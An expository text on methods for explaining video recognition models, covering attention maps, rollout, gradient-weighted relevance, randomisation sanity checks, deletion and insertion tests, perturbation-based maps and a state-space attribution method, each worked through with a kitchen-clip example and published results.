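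Attention maps are usually drawn from the last layer, where the class token gathers information for the final time. By then the other tokens have already exchanged information, so a bright cell at the plate's position may reflect the hand or the rack, as in a Grad-CAM map. In an early layer, each token still resembles its own block of the clip, but most of the class token's processing happens in later layers.

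When a model processes text as well as video, researchers can display other rows of the attention matrix. In *One Prior, Two Dynamics*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a video generator a clip and a question about the action in it, then displayed the attention between the text and the video. The bright area followed the hands and the objects they handled, though Jiang and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative.

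### How the model's design limits the map

The simple procedure works for the version of ViViT that uses joint space-time attention. Every token can attend to every other token, so the class token's row of attention weights covers the whole clip. We can therefore compare the weight on the plate in the first frame directly with the weight on the hand in the last.

Arnab and colleagues also describe a factorised encoder, which *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Transformers in Low-Labeled Video Recognition* (2022) lists as one of the two most accurate ViViT variants for video classification. It processes space and time in two separate transformers. The first summarises each time step separately, and the second receives only these summaries and exchanges information between them. In a version with class tokens, the first transformer therefore provides a spatial map for each time step, and the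 second one weight per time step.

Spatial maps of this kind can mislead when played as a video, because the weights within each time step add up to one whether or not that step matters to the label. Suppose the plate has a spatial weight of 0.4 at a step whose temporal weight is 0.05, and the rack has a spatial weight of 0.1 at a step whose temporal weight is 0.5. In the spatial maps, the plate looks four times as important as the rack. Multiplying the spatial and temporal weights gives 0.02 for the plate and 0.05 for the rack, which reverses the order.

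In each layer of TimeSformer, the divided attention designed by Bertasius and colleagues is computed first over time and then over space. Each patch of an 8-frame clip has 9 temporal weights and 197 spatial ones, counting one for the class token in each set. No single weight connects the plate in frame 5 with a patch at another position in frame 2, so we have to estimate that connection by multiplying two weights. If a patch on the plate in frame 5 has a spatial weight of 0.3 for a patch on the hand, and the hand patch has a temporal weight of 0.4 for the same position in frame 2, the product is 0.12.

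The temporal weights also compare fixed positions, not objects, so a temporal map drawn at one position doesn't follow a moving plate. If the hand had not yet arrived in frame 2, the weight of 0.4 refers to bare worktop. The class token is also difficult to map because it belongs to no frame or position, and its map depends on how the software handles it in each of the two steps.

Video Swin has no class token whose attention weights could serve as a map. It averages its final tokens instead, and Liu and colleagues confine attention to separate windows, so no row of weights covers the entire clip. We could add up the attention that each token receives within its window, but every window of the same size would then have the same average brightness, even if one contained the action and another a blank wall. In a window of 8 by 7 by 7 tokens, for example, each of the 392 rows adds up to one,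 so the tokens receive an average of one unit each. Grad-CAM is a more natural choice for this model because such a map can rank places within a window but can't show which window mattered.

### Following attention through the layers

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout to deal with the mixing of tokens. Rollout estimates how much of each original token reaches the class token through all the layers, instead of displaying one layer's weights.

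Attention is not the only route by which information moves up. Each layer adds the result of attention to the token's previous state, through what is called a residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema represent both routes by averaging the table of attention weights, *W*, with the identity matrix, *I*, in which every token gives all its weight to itself:

*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*.

Averaging the attention weights over the heads gives each layer one table. Multiplying the tables of successive layers then adds up the strengths of all paths from an input token to a final one, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

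The example model has two layers and two tokens, one for the plate and one for the rack. Each pair of numbers lists the weight on the plate first and the weight on the rack second.

| Receiving token | Layer 1, raw | Layer 1, averaged with *I* | Layer 2, raw | Layer 2, averaged with *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Rack | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 |

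In the last layer, the plate token's raw weights are 0.2 for the plate and 0.8 for the rack, which suggests that it draws mostly on the rack. For rollout, we multiply the averaged table of layer 2 by that of layer 1. The plate token's share of the original plate is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, and its share of the original rack is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48, so the plate now ranks slightly above the rack.

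Most of the change comes from the identity matrix. Multiplying the raw tables without it would give the plate 0.28 and the rack 0.72, so the rack would still have the larger share. The equal split between attention and the residual connection is assumed rather than measured. If we assumed that nine tenths of the information took the residual route, the plate's share would be 0.88. Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the further processing inside each layer. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes rollout as propagation through attention, which need not match how the model's internal states change.

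Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text. They trained a 6-layer transformer to read the start of a sentence and predict whether its verb should be singular or plural, which it did with 96% accuracy. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" symbol and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Across 2,000 sentences, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the class token's raw weights in the last layer and 0.71 with its rollout weights. Raw weights in the third and fourth layers had slightly negative correlations, so picking a layer because its map looks clear is risky.

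Rollout's improvement over raw attention almost disappeared on a pretrained sentiment classifier. Abnar and Zuidema compared the weights with input gradients for 100 examples and found average correlations of 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. The verb task has one subject that should decide the answer, and its model was small. It is unclear which result a video transformer would resemble, and I would not assume the better one.

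The same study offers attention flow as an alternative, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities and calculates the most that could flow from an input token to the class token. Its correlation on the verb task was 0.70, about the same as rollout's at the last layer. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes both methods as complements to raw attention maps. However, attention flow is hardly practical for video because its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. A ViViT clip would require about 600 million times as much computation as a 20-token sentence in a model of the same depth.

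### Making the map specific to a class

Raw attention and rollout give the same map for every class because the model computes the attention weights before it computes the class scores. For a given clip, the map for "put-down plate" is identical to the map for "pick-up plate", and combining the weights more carefully can't change this. If a kitchen model has separate verb and noun outputs that use the same class token, they also share one map. That map can't show whether the plate helped the model predict the noun while the hand helped it predict the verb.

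Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, start from a chosen class and work backwards. They assign the class a relevance of one and divide that relevance among the inputs of each layer according to their contributions. Attention multiplies two quantities that both come from the input, so a simple division rule wouldn't keep the total constant. They therefore rescale the shares at these steps to keep the total at one.

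When the calculation reaches an attention layer, every attention weight has a relevance. The method multiplies it by the gradient of the class output with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. For layer *b* this gives

*Ā<sub>b</sub>* = *I* + mean over heads of max(0, *G<sub>b</sub>* ⊙ *R<sub>b</sub>*),

where *G<sub>b</sub>* contains the gradients, *R<sub>b</sub>* contains the relevances and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The method then multiplies these tables across layers, as rollout does, and displays the class token's row.

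About three months later, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) published a simpler version in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. It replaces the relevances with the attention weights themselves, so it needs only the weights and their gradients. Suppose one head gives the plate 0.6 and the rack 0.4, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. A plain average gives 0.4 and 0.6, which favours the rack. Suppose also that, for "put-down plate", the gradient is 2 for the first head's weight on the plate, −1 for the second head's weight on the rack, and zero for the other two weights. Multiplying these two weights by their gradients gives 1.2 for the plate and −0.8 for the rack. The method sets the negative product to zero and averages over the heads, which gives 0.6 for the plate and 0 for the rack. Another class would have different gradients and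 could produce a map that favours the rack.

Chefer and colleagues tested the first version on ImageNet photographs with an image transformer. They ran a deletion test that recorded accuracy instead of confidence. They then repeated the test but removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, in which case accuracy should stay high if the map is good. They also compared the maps with outlines of the objects.

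| Method | Highest-ranked pixels masked first, AUC (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked pixels masked first, AUC (higher is better) | Overlap with object outline (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM on attention weights | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Class-specific relevance | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

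The relevance method does best on all three measures, but its lead over rollout in the second column is small. When Chefer and colleagues applied it to the last layer alone, the first figure rose only from 17.03 to 18.01, so most of the improvement over raw attention comes from weighting the last layer's attention rather than following attention through all the layers. Grad-CAM's poor result is for the variant that uses the class token's attention weights, so it doesn't apply to Grad-CAM on a 3D network.

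Neither paper reports an equivalent result for video, where the method needs more memory. Storing all of ViViT's attention weights at once as 32-bit numbers takes about 5.7 gigabytes, and their gradients take as much again. Gradients in vision transformers also tend to be noisy. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that correcting the gradients made its own explanations up to 1.6 times as faithful. Its approach differs from that of Chefer and colleagues, but the same noise could affect a method that multiplies attention by gradients.

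### A version built for video

*STAA* (Wang and Liu, 2024), short for spatio-temporal attention attribution, presents a method for video transformers that produces a score and a spatial map for each frame. The method averages the attention weights from the last layer of TimeSformer over the heads. The mean of the resulting values over a frame's patches is the frame's score, and the individual patch values form its spatial map.

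The raw maps flickered from frame to frame and often covered whole frames. To reduce this, Wang and Liu keep only patches whose value is at least one standard deviation above the frame's average and set the rest to zero. They then rescale each frame so that its brightest patch has the value one. As a result, a frame with nearly even attention can look as sharply focused as one with a strong peak. Brightness in the finished video cannot be compared between frames, so readers interested in timing need the separate frame scores.

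The description also does not make entirely clear which attention weights the map shows. The formula defines a row of weights for each patch, but the algorithm uses a single value for each patch. The main formula is also for joint attention, although the model's reported accuracy of 78.0% on Kinetics-400 matches the TimeSformer variant with divided attention. Anyone reproducing the maps would have to check the code to resolve both points.

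Wang and Liu evaluated the method on 12,000 Kinetics-400 videos, thirty for each class. They masked 70% of the regions that the map ranked as important and compared the predictions before and after. Their faithfulness score is 0.190 for the raw maps and 0.844 for the cleaned ones, which they interpret as a large improvement. But the formula they print is one minus the average change in the prediction, so a score near one means that masking the supposedly important regions barely changed the prediction. Either the formula or the interpretation is wrong, and if the formula is right, the raw maps were more faithful.

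A second measure checks whether the prediction changes more as more of the ranked regions are masked. The cleaned maps score 0.850 and the raw ones 0.496. This is weak support, because masking more of a clip would normally change the prediction more even if the regions came in random order. The comparison with two other methods is also not quite fair, since one of them, LIME, explains a single-frame image classifier, not TimeSformer.

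The claim about speed is better supported. The attention method took 0.16 seconds per video, compared with 5.59 seconds for SHAP, which tests combinations of video segments, and 46.83 seconds for LIME, which masks parts of each frame a thousand times. This speed is an advantage for live video, but only if the maps are also faithful.

### Why a high weight may not mean importance

A token's contribution depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. In the equations of Bertasius and colleagues, each head multiplies every value vector by its weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through another learned matrix. Suppose the rack has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.01, while a plate has a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2. The plate's weighted vector has length 0.2, about 22 times the rack's 0.009, but the map would still show the rack as nine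 times brighter. Even a long vector may have little effect if the later layers are insensitive to its direction.

The residual connection causes a different error. Suppose the class token gathers information about the plate in layer 6 and retains it to the end. Because the token already holds this information, its attention in layer 12 may go mostly to the rack. The last layer's map then marks the rack, although the prediction rests on information gathered six layers earlier. Rollout attempts to correct this, but it relies on an assumption about how much information passes through attention and how much through the residual connection.

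Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that processes each token separately after attention has mixed them. An MLP can turn a faint trace of movement into a strong signal for "put-down", or suppress a signal that attention weighted heavily. An attention map shows neither effect. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* explains image transformers through the tokens' states between layers and bypasses the attention modules. On one image transformer, its explanations reached a faithfulness of 94.1%, measured by how much of the class output they recover. The states contain the results of attention, but the explanations did not need the attention weights.

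Averaging heads can hide what each one does. Chefer and colleagues (2021) cite earlier work on text which found that heads differ in importance, and argue that a plain average therefore distorts the map. If one head out of twelve follows the hand and affects the class score, while the others attend to the worktop and have little effect, the average will mostly show the worktop. Attention weights are also never negative, so evidence for and against a class looks alike. In a text example from Abnar and Zuidema, the model correctly chose a singular verb to agree with "article", but rollout also gave a high weight to the plural "systems", which could only have misled the model.

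Some high attention weights are artefacts. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that a small share of tokens in large image transformers, often in plain background, develop unusually long vectors. These tokens retained little information about their own part of the image and more about the image as a whole. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the models use them as storage space. Other tokens attend to them, so bright specks appear in the attention map over empty sky or wall.

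Their remedy is to add a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the picture. The model can store general information in these instead, and the attention maps become much smoother, but the model has to be trained with the registers in place. In 2025, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* offered a way to treat existing models by finding the few neurons that produce the long vectors and moving their activity to an added token.

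Both studies concern image models, but video transformers may well have the same problem, since they often start from image weights and process many nearly identical background patches. A bright spot on the kitchen wall could mean that the model relies on the room as a shortcut or that it uses a wall token for storage. The attention map looks the same in either case, and cutting the wall out of the clip may not show which explanation is right if the model then stores the information in another token.

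### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers working on text were debating attention as an explanation before video transformers existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. They compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of removing each word, and often found weak agreement. They then shuffled the weights for individual texts. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. They argue that if quite different weights lead to the same answer, we cannot justifiably present the original weights as the reason for it.

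Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Their main objection is that Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights for one text at a time and left the rest of the network as it was. A trained network computes these weights by a rule that applies to all inputs, so it may be unable to produce the alternative ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention, which was harder but still possible. They also set all the attention weights to the same value and found that accuracy barely fell on some of the datasets. Attention contributed little to accuracy on those datasets, so they were poor tests of whether it explains anything.

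In another experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the learned attention weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. The model did better with these weights than with weights trained to differ from them, which suggests that the original weights captured something about the task. They conclude that attention can provide *an* explanation, even if it isn't the only possible one.

The two sides disagree partly about what an explanation has to do. If it only has to give a plausible account of a prediction, the existence of other accounts is not much of an objection, but it is a serious one if the explanation has to identify what the model relied on. Abnar and Zuidema take a middle position. They accept that attention isn't the same as explanation but think it can still support meaningful interpretations. Jain and Wallace's doubts matter more to someone who needs to know whether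 a kitchen model relies on the draining rack, because a plausible account isn't enough for that.

Their experiments don't transfer directly to video. The recurrent networks had one attention layer close to the output, while ViViT-B has 12 layers, so altering the weights in one of them leaves many other routes for information to reach the output. If anything, this makes a last-layer map harder to defend. Both kinds of model mix information before attention, since a recurrent network's state for one word already includes information about its neighbours.

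TimeSformer offers a rough parallel to the alternative weights. With joint attention, it reaches 77.4% on Kinetics-400 and 58.5% on Something-Something V2, each within one percentage point of the version with divided attention, even though the two versions route information through the clip quite differently. Wiegreffe and Pinter could fairly answer that these are separate models and that each map might correctly explain its own. The accuracies show only that models can perform well with different patterns of attention.

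We can easily adapt the equal-weights test by running the plate clip through ViViT again, with the class token's last-layer weights on the clip's tokens replaced by their average, and comparing the score for "put-down plate" before and after. If the score hardly changes, the pattern in the last-layer map made little difference to that prediction, even if it outlined the hand neatly.

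## Tests of whether a map reflects what the model computes

Averaging the attention weights in one layer tests only that layer, and only in a transformer. For a few networks, a proof such as the one behind HiResCAM shows that a map divides up the class score exactly. Most video models require experiments, in which researchers can damage the model and see whether the map changes, or damage the clip where the map is brightest and see whether the prediction changes.

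### Scrambling the model

Some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using any trained model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore warns against judging maps by eye and proposes two randomisation tests.

One test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, from the layer that produces the class scores down towards the input, and computes a new map after each step. If the map for a photograph of a bird stays the same once all the weights are random, it can't help anyone find faults in what the network learned. The other test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right. This network can only memorise the labels and does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ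 from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. In the weight test, its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map pixel by pixel, also failed. The common claim that Grad-CAM failed is wrong and probably comes from confusing it with Guided Grad-CAM.

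Grad-CAM passed less clearly than plain gradients did. As random values replaced an ImageNet classifier's weights, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two guided methods, according to one index of image similarity. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth patches enlarged from a small grid, which may keep this index high even when the patches move. Adebayo and colleagues also found that, for some methods, visual inspection and numerical measures gave different results. When a method multiplies gradients by pixel values, the outline of the bird remains visible after several blocks of layers have become random, although the ranking of the signed values no longer resembles the original.

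The results also depend on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even an untrained network may produce a map that highlights it. That map would resemble the trained network's map even if the method had no fault. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which the trained and untrained networks should rely on different regions. In one, they placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and took the label from the espresso. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both pictures. This held for guided backpropagation as well as plain gradients. They did not test Grad-CAM, and their evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that a method may fail the test on ordinary photographs because of the photographs themselves.

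They also argue that the test may be too easy to pass, and a simple example supports them. If we invert the brightness of every Grad-CAM map, so that the brightest cells become the darkest, the inverted maps change as much as the originals when we scramble the model's weights. They therefore pass the test as well as the originals do, even though they rank the cells' importance backwards. Passing is necessary for a method to be faithful, but not sufficient.

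Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, ran the weight test on VideoMamba, described below, using 300 clips from Something-Something V2. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, passed easily, with a correlation of only 0.06 between maps from the trained and the scrambled model. Yet its maps for the predicted class and the runner-up had a correlation of 0.71. A separate comparison with classes picked at random gave nearly the same figure, 0.70, so evidence shared by the top two classes is unlikely to explain the similarity. Layer-CAM's maps depend on what the model learned but reveal little about why it predicted one label rather than another.

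### Removing parts of the clip

Deletion and insertion, which Hartley and colleagues used to compare SWAG-V with Grad-CAM, test the ranking that a map gives to the parts of a clip. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, write the altered clip as

*X′* = *H* ⊙ *X* + (1 − *H*) ⊙ *B*,

where *X* is the original clip, *B* is a filler clip and *H* contains a one for every point that stays and a zero for every point that the filler replaces. Deletion turns ones into zeros from the top of the ranking down, and insertion turns zeros into ones in the same order. The model's average confidence over all steps approximates the area under the curve.

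Suppose a kitchen clip is divided into four cells, one each for the plate and the draining rack in the early and late halves. A map ranks them in the order late plate, early plate, late rack, early rack. The model's confidence in "put-down plate" is 0.90 with the whole clip and 0.05 with only filler. The table compares this ranking with its reverse.

| Step | Deletion, map's ranking | Insertion, map's ranking | Deletion, reversed | Insertion, reversed |
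|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.213 | 0.758 | 0.545 | 0.425 |

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives 0.545 for the map and −0.120 for its reverse, so the map does better on this test. Some researchers also delete the lowest-ranked cells first. With the same filler, this adds no information beyond the insertion test, because removing the two lowest cells produces the same clip as restoring the two highest.

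This example ranks all four cells together, which Trędowicz and colleagues call the joint level. They add two others. At the temporal level they rank whole frames, so the first step would remove both the plate and the rack from the late half. At the spatial level they rank patches within each frame, so the first step would remove the plate from both halves and leave the rack. A map that highlights the plate in the wrong half does well at the spatial level and badly at the temporal level, a difference that a single joint score could hide.

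In experiments by Li and colleagues, different versions of these tests ranked the same explanation methods differently, and some versions gave random maps better scores than real ones. They blame deletion in particular. A clip with scattered holes can be an adversarial input, in which the holes themselves happen to push the model towards a wrong answer and lower its confidence, even though the evidence for its original answer is still there.

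One proposal is to grade the tests themselves. For every pair of clips, it measures how similarly a test ranks the explanation methods on the two clips, giving more weight to clips on which most methods beat a random map. A test with a high average counts as reliable. The comparison with random maps is sensible, but the demand for consistency is harder to defend. One method may be better for clips with a moving camera and another for clips with a still one, in which case a good test would rank them differently. A test that always favoured larger maps, as insertion tends to, would also be very consistent, whether or not those maps reflected what the model computes.

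### What fills the gap

A video model requires a value for every pixel in every frame, so researchers who remove a region must fill it with other values. The replacement removes some kinds of evidence, keeps others and adds content that wasn't in the original footage.

| Filler | Evidence that remains | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Colour, rough shape and coarse movement | A soft patch in an otherwise sharp clip |
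| Mean value of the clip or dataset | Almost nothing in the region | A flat patch with edges, which can flicker between frames |
| Frozen frame | Appearance of objects and scene | An abrupt stop, and a jump when movement resumes |
| Dropped tokens | Nothing from the region | A shorter sequence in which distant tokens become neighbours |

The choice of replacement can change the result. If we blur the hand frame by frame, a pale smudge still moves down towards the worktop, so a model that relies on the downward movement may lose little confidence. We might then wrongly conclude that the hand didn't matter. Freezing the same frames removes the movement but leaves the hand, so a model that recognises the plate would be unaffected. Replacing the hand with the mean value removes both its appearance and its movement, so we can't tell which one the model used.

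In *REVEX*, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) first tried filling regions with a flat colour such as black. This disturbed their models so much that they failed to recognise the action whichever region was covered. The team switched to a Gaussian blur that fades in at the edges, which keeps the altered clip closer to ordinary video. They also suggest measuring how quickly a model's confidence falls when the clip is damaged at random, and accounting for this when scoring a map.

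Dropping tokens avoids invented colours, but it works only for models that accept sequences of variable length, which rules out 3D convolutional networks because they need the full grid. In *READ*, Trędowicz and colleagues used both MASK, which fills regions with a mean value, and PRUNE, which drops their tokens. The mean is given as the dataset's in the main text but as the clip's in the appendix. When they weakened one setting of their method, its joint score on Something-Something V2 clearly rose under MASK and clearly fell under PRUNE, so whether the change seemed to help depended on the protocol.

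Retraining the network can avoid this problem. Li and colleagues describe a test by Hooker and colleagues that replaces the highest-ranked regions in the training data with filler and trains the network again, so that the filler is familiar to it. Retraining takes a lot of computation for video. Another limitation is that the test measures whether the removed regions contain information a network can learn from, even if the original network never used it.

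### Searching for the evidence

Perturbation can also produce a map. In the simplest method, occlusion, researchers slide a grey block over the clip and record how far the class score falls at each position. Occlusion needs no access to gradients or attention weights, so it works on any architecture.

Occlusion can miss evidence that the clip contains twice. If the plate and the rack are each enough for "put-down plate", covering either one changes little and both look unimportant. Extremal Perturbation, an image method by Fong and colleagues, looks for sufficient evidence instead. It searches for the small region that keeps confidence highest when everything else is blurred. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, extended it to video. For a mask *M* that keeps a share *v* of the clip's *THW* points, the search is

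*M<sub>v</sub>* = argmax over *M* of *p<sub>c</sub>*(*M* ⊗ *X*), with Σ *M* = *vTHW*,

where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the probability of the class and *M* ⊗ *X* is the clip with everything outside the mask blurred. The full method repeats this for several values of *v* and keeps the smallest mask whose probability exceeds a chosen limit. In the kitchen example it might keep only the plate or only the rack, and the dark remainder would not be irrelevant.

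An unconstrained search finds adversarial masks, scattered specks that happen to produce a high probability. Extremal Perturbation prevents this by smoothing the mask within each image, but in a video the mask can still jump from frame to frame. Li and colleagues therefore added a penalty that gathers the kept points into small ellipsoids spanning several frames, and named the result Spatio-Temporal Extremal Perturbation (STEP). Without the penalty, the search on R(2+1)D tended to select the first and last frames. The frame it ranked highest fell inside the annotated action in 34% of EPIC-Kitchens clips, compared with 47% for STEP. Simple smoothing over time reached 46%, so it achieved most of the gain on this network without the special penalty.

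The 2020 paper compares STEP with Grad-CAM only by checking whether a map's brightest point lies in a box drawn around the person or object. With R(2+1)D on UCF101-24, a subset of UCF-101 that has such boxes, the point was inside the box for 56.7% of STEP maps and 47.5% of Grad-CAM maps. The paper leaves Grad-CAM out of its timing test because the network's last grid gives only two different maps for 16 frames.

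*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) introduces AOSA, a method in which the occluding block follows movement in the video. A fixed block can cover a hand at the start of a clip and bare worktop later. AOSA places small squares on a regular grid in the first frame and moves each one along the optical flow, an estimate of how every point shifts between frames. It then joins each square with the three whose movements are most similar, so that one mask can cover several parts of the same arm. It rates points as more important when the model's score is low with them covered. A faster version uses an estimate from one gradient instead of running the model many times.

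Uchiyama and colleagues used deletion and insertion to compare the methods on the UCF-101 test videos. R3D is a 3D network with unsplit filters. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of a clip.

| Method | Deletion, R3D / R(2+1)D (lower is better) | Insertion, R3D / R(2+1)D (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.206 / 0.245 | 0.632 / 0.674 | 0.426 / 0.429 |
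| Fixed-block occlusion | 0.160 / 0.225 | 0.585 / 0.644 | 0.424 / 0.419 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.058 / 0.056 | 0.357 / 0.275 | 0.299 / 0.219 |
| STEP | 0.146 / 0.150 | 0.560 / 0.607 | 0.414 / 0.457 |
| AOSA | 0.158 / 0.182 | 0.646 / 0.688 | 0.489 / 0.507 |

AOSA has the best combined score on both networks. SmoothGrad is by far the best at deletion but the worst at insertion, which Uchiyama and colleagues attribute to the shapes of the maps. SmoothGrad marks scattered points, while Grad-CAM marks large connected areas. Removing scattered points quickly disrupts the clip, but putting them back restores little of it.

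On these networks, Grad-CAM's grid is 1 by 4 by 4, so its map is the same in every frame and contains no information about timing. Its joint score on UCF-101 still roughly matches STEP's, so that score is weak evidence of whether a map gets the timing right. On R3D, Grad-CAM takes 0.02 seconds per map and STEP takes 18.7.

The same study includes a rare test of attention rollout on a video transformer. On TimeSformer with Kinetics-400 clips, rollout's combined score was 0.043 and AOSA's was 0.069. Every method scored below 0.08, so the ranking is much less certain than on the 3D networks. Uchiyama and colleagues also scrambled R3D layer by layer and showed that AOSA's maps break up, but they give no numbers for this.

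### Ten methods on three networks

In *REVEX*, a wider comparison, Gaya-Morey and colleagues adapted six removal methods to video and tested them alongside four existing ones. They used three networks: TimeSformer and two models built on an image network, TANet and TPN. For each of three datasets, they chose 30 videos that all three networks classified correctly.

Video LIME, the most successful of the six, divides the clip into about 200 patches of similar colour that extend over several frames. It blurs roughly half of them at random, repeats this a thousand times and fits a linear model that predicts the confidence from which patches are visible. Each patch's coefficient is its importance. Video Kernel-SHAP weights the samples differently. Video RISE uses a regular grid and scores each cell by the average confidence over the samples in which it is visible. Video SOS slides a block over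 the clip. Video LOCO blurs one patch at a time, and Video UP blurs all patches except one.

| Method | Deletion, TANet / TPN (lower is better) | Insertion, TANet / TPN (higher is better) | Brightest point inside the box, TANet / TPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video LIME | 0.169 / 0.150 | 0.765 / 0.765 | 33% / 33% |
| Video Kernel-SHAP | 0.217 / 0.184 | 0.718 / 0.691 | 37% / 30% |
| Video RISE | 0.217 / 0.179 | 0.735 / 0.670 | 40% / 33% |
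| Saliency Tubes | 0.219 / 0.170 | 0.717 / 0.708 | 30% / 27% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.318 / 0.197 | 0.642 / 0.689 | 13% / 10% |
| Video LOCO | 0.312 / 0.242 | 0.635 / 0.657 | 27% / 37% |
| AOSA | 0.368 / 0.350 | 0.619 / 0.576 | 27% / 23% |
| AOSA, single region | 0.379 / 0.363 | 0.591 / 0.571 | 23% / 30% |
| Video SOS | 0.380 / 0.258 | 0.592 / 0.571 | 40% / 53% |
| Video UP | 0.429 / 0.404 | 0.532 / 0.461 | 33% / 23% |

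Video LIME also ranked first on TimeSformer, with 0.195 for deletion and 0.812 for insertion. Grad-CAM has no scores there because Gaya-Morey and colleagues treated it as incompatible with the architecture, although versions for transformers exist. Video UP probably scored poorly because nearly all of its samples were almost entirely blurred, and a model can't recognise much in such samples, regardless of which patch stays sharp.

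AOSA beat Grad-CAM on every 3D network in its developers' own tests, but lost to it on both TANet and TPN in Gaya-Morey and colleagues' study. The two studies used different networks and mostly different videos, and may also have used different fillers. For consistency, Gaya-Morey and colleagues used the same blur to compute their six maps and to score all ten. Video LIME's ranking therefore came from clips damaged in almost the same way as the test clips, while Grad-CAM's came from undamaged clips, so some of LIME's lead may come from the filler. In both studies, the winning method was one the researchers had developed or adapted themselves, and I would want to see an independent comparison with a second filler before choosing between the methods.

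Grad-CAM is faster than Video LIME, however. It took under five seconds per clip at reduced resolution, whereas Video LIME needs a thousand forward passes. The difference hardly matters when studying a handful of failures, but it does when producing maps for a whole dataset.

### Separating place from time in a state-space model

VideoMamba belongs to a third family of video models, the state-space models. It processes the tokens in order and updates a fixed-size summary, called the state, at each one. It has no attention weights to display. READ, published in October 2026, uses the form of these updates to compute how much each token contributes to the final state.

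In simplified form, the state after each token is a fraction of the previous state plus the new input. If the fraction is one half and three tokens add 4, 2 and 1 in that order, the final state is 4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 3, and each token has contributed 1. In VideoMamba the fractions and inputs depend on the clip, but they are fixed numbers once the clip has passed through, so the same sum gives each token's contribution. READ then estimates how much each contribution affects the class score. This step is approximate because later blocks transform the output of earlier ones. Computing the map takes one forward pass and no gradients.

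Trędowicz and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. One of them, COIN, consists of instructional videos with marked steps, and only 706 of its test clips were still available online. They also tested two control maps that ignore the clip's content, one always brightest in the centre and the other random. The scores below are insertion minus deletion for a small VideoMamba under MASK. MambaLRP passes relevance backwards through the network by fixed rules, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from an empty clip to the real one.

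| Method | Temporal: COIN / Kinetics-400 / Something-Something V2 | Spatial: COIN / Kinetics-400 / Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|
| READ | 0.298 / 0.144 / 0.154 | 0.467 / 0.433 / 0.364 |
| MambaLRP | 0.253 / 0.139 / 0.184 | 0.564 / 0.536 / 0.451 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 / 0.074 / 0.081 | 0.250 / 0.236 / 0.205 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.063 / 0.049 / 0.095 | 0.209 / 0.241 / 0.281 |
| Centre | −0.003 / −0.010 / −0.010 | 0.009 / 0.053 / 0.101 |
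| Random | −0.018 / −0.024 / −0.025 | −0.032 / −0.029 / −0.031 |

The random maps score slightly below zero because the test stops after 14 of 16 equal steps, which on average leaves a little more of the clip visible during deletion than during insertion. Every real method beats both controls at both levels. Temporal scores are much lower than spatial ones, probably because neighbouring frames show nearly the same thing, so losing one has little effect.

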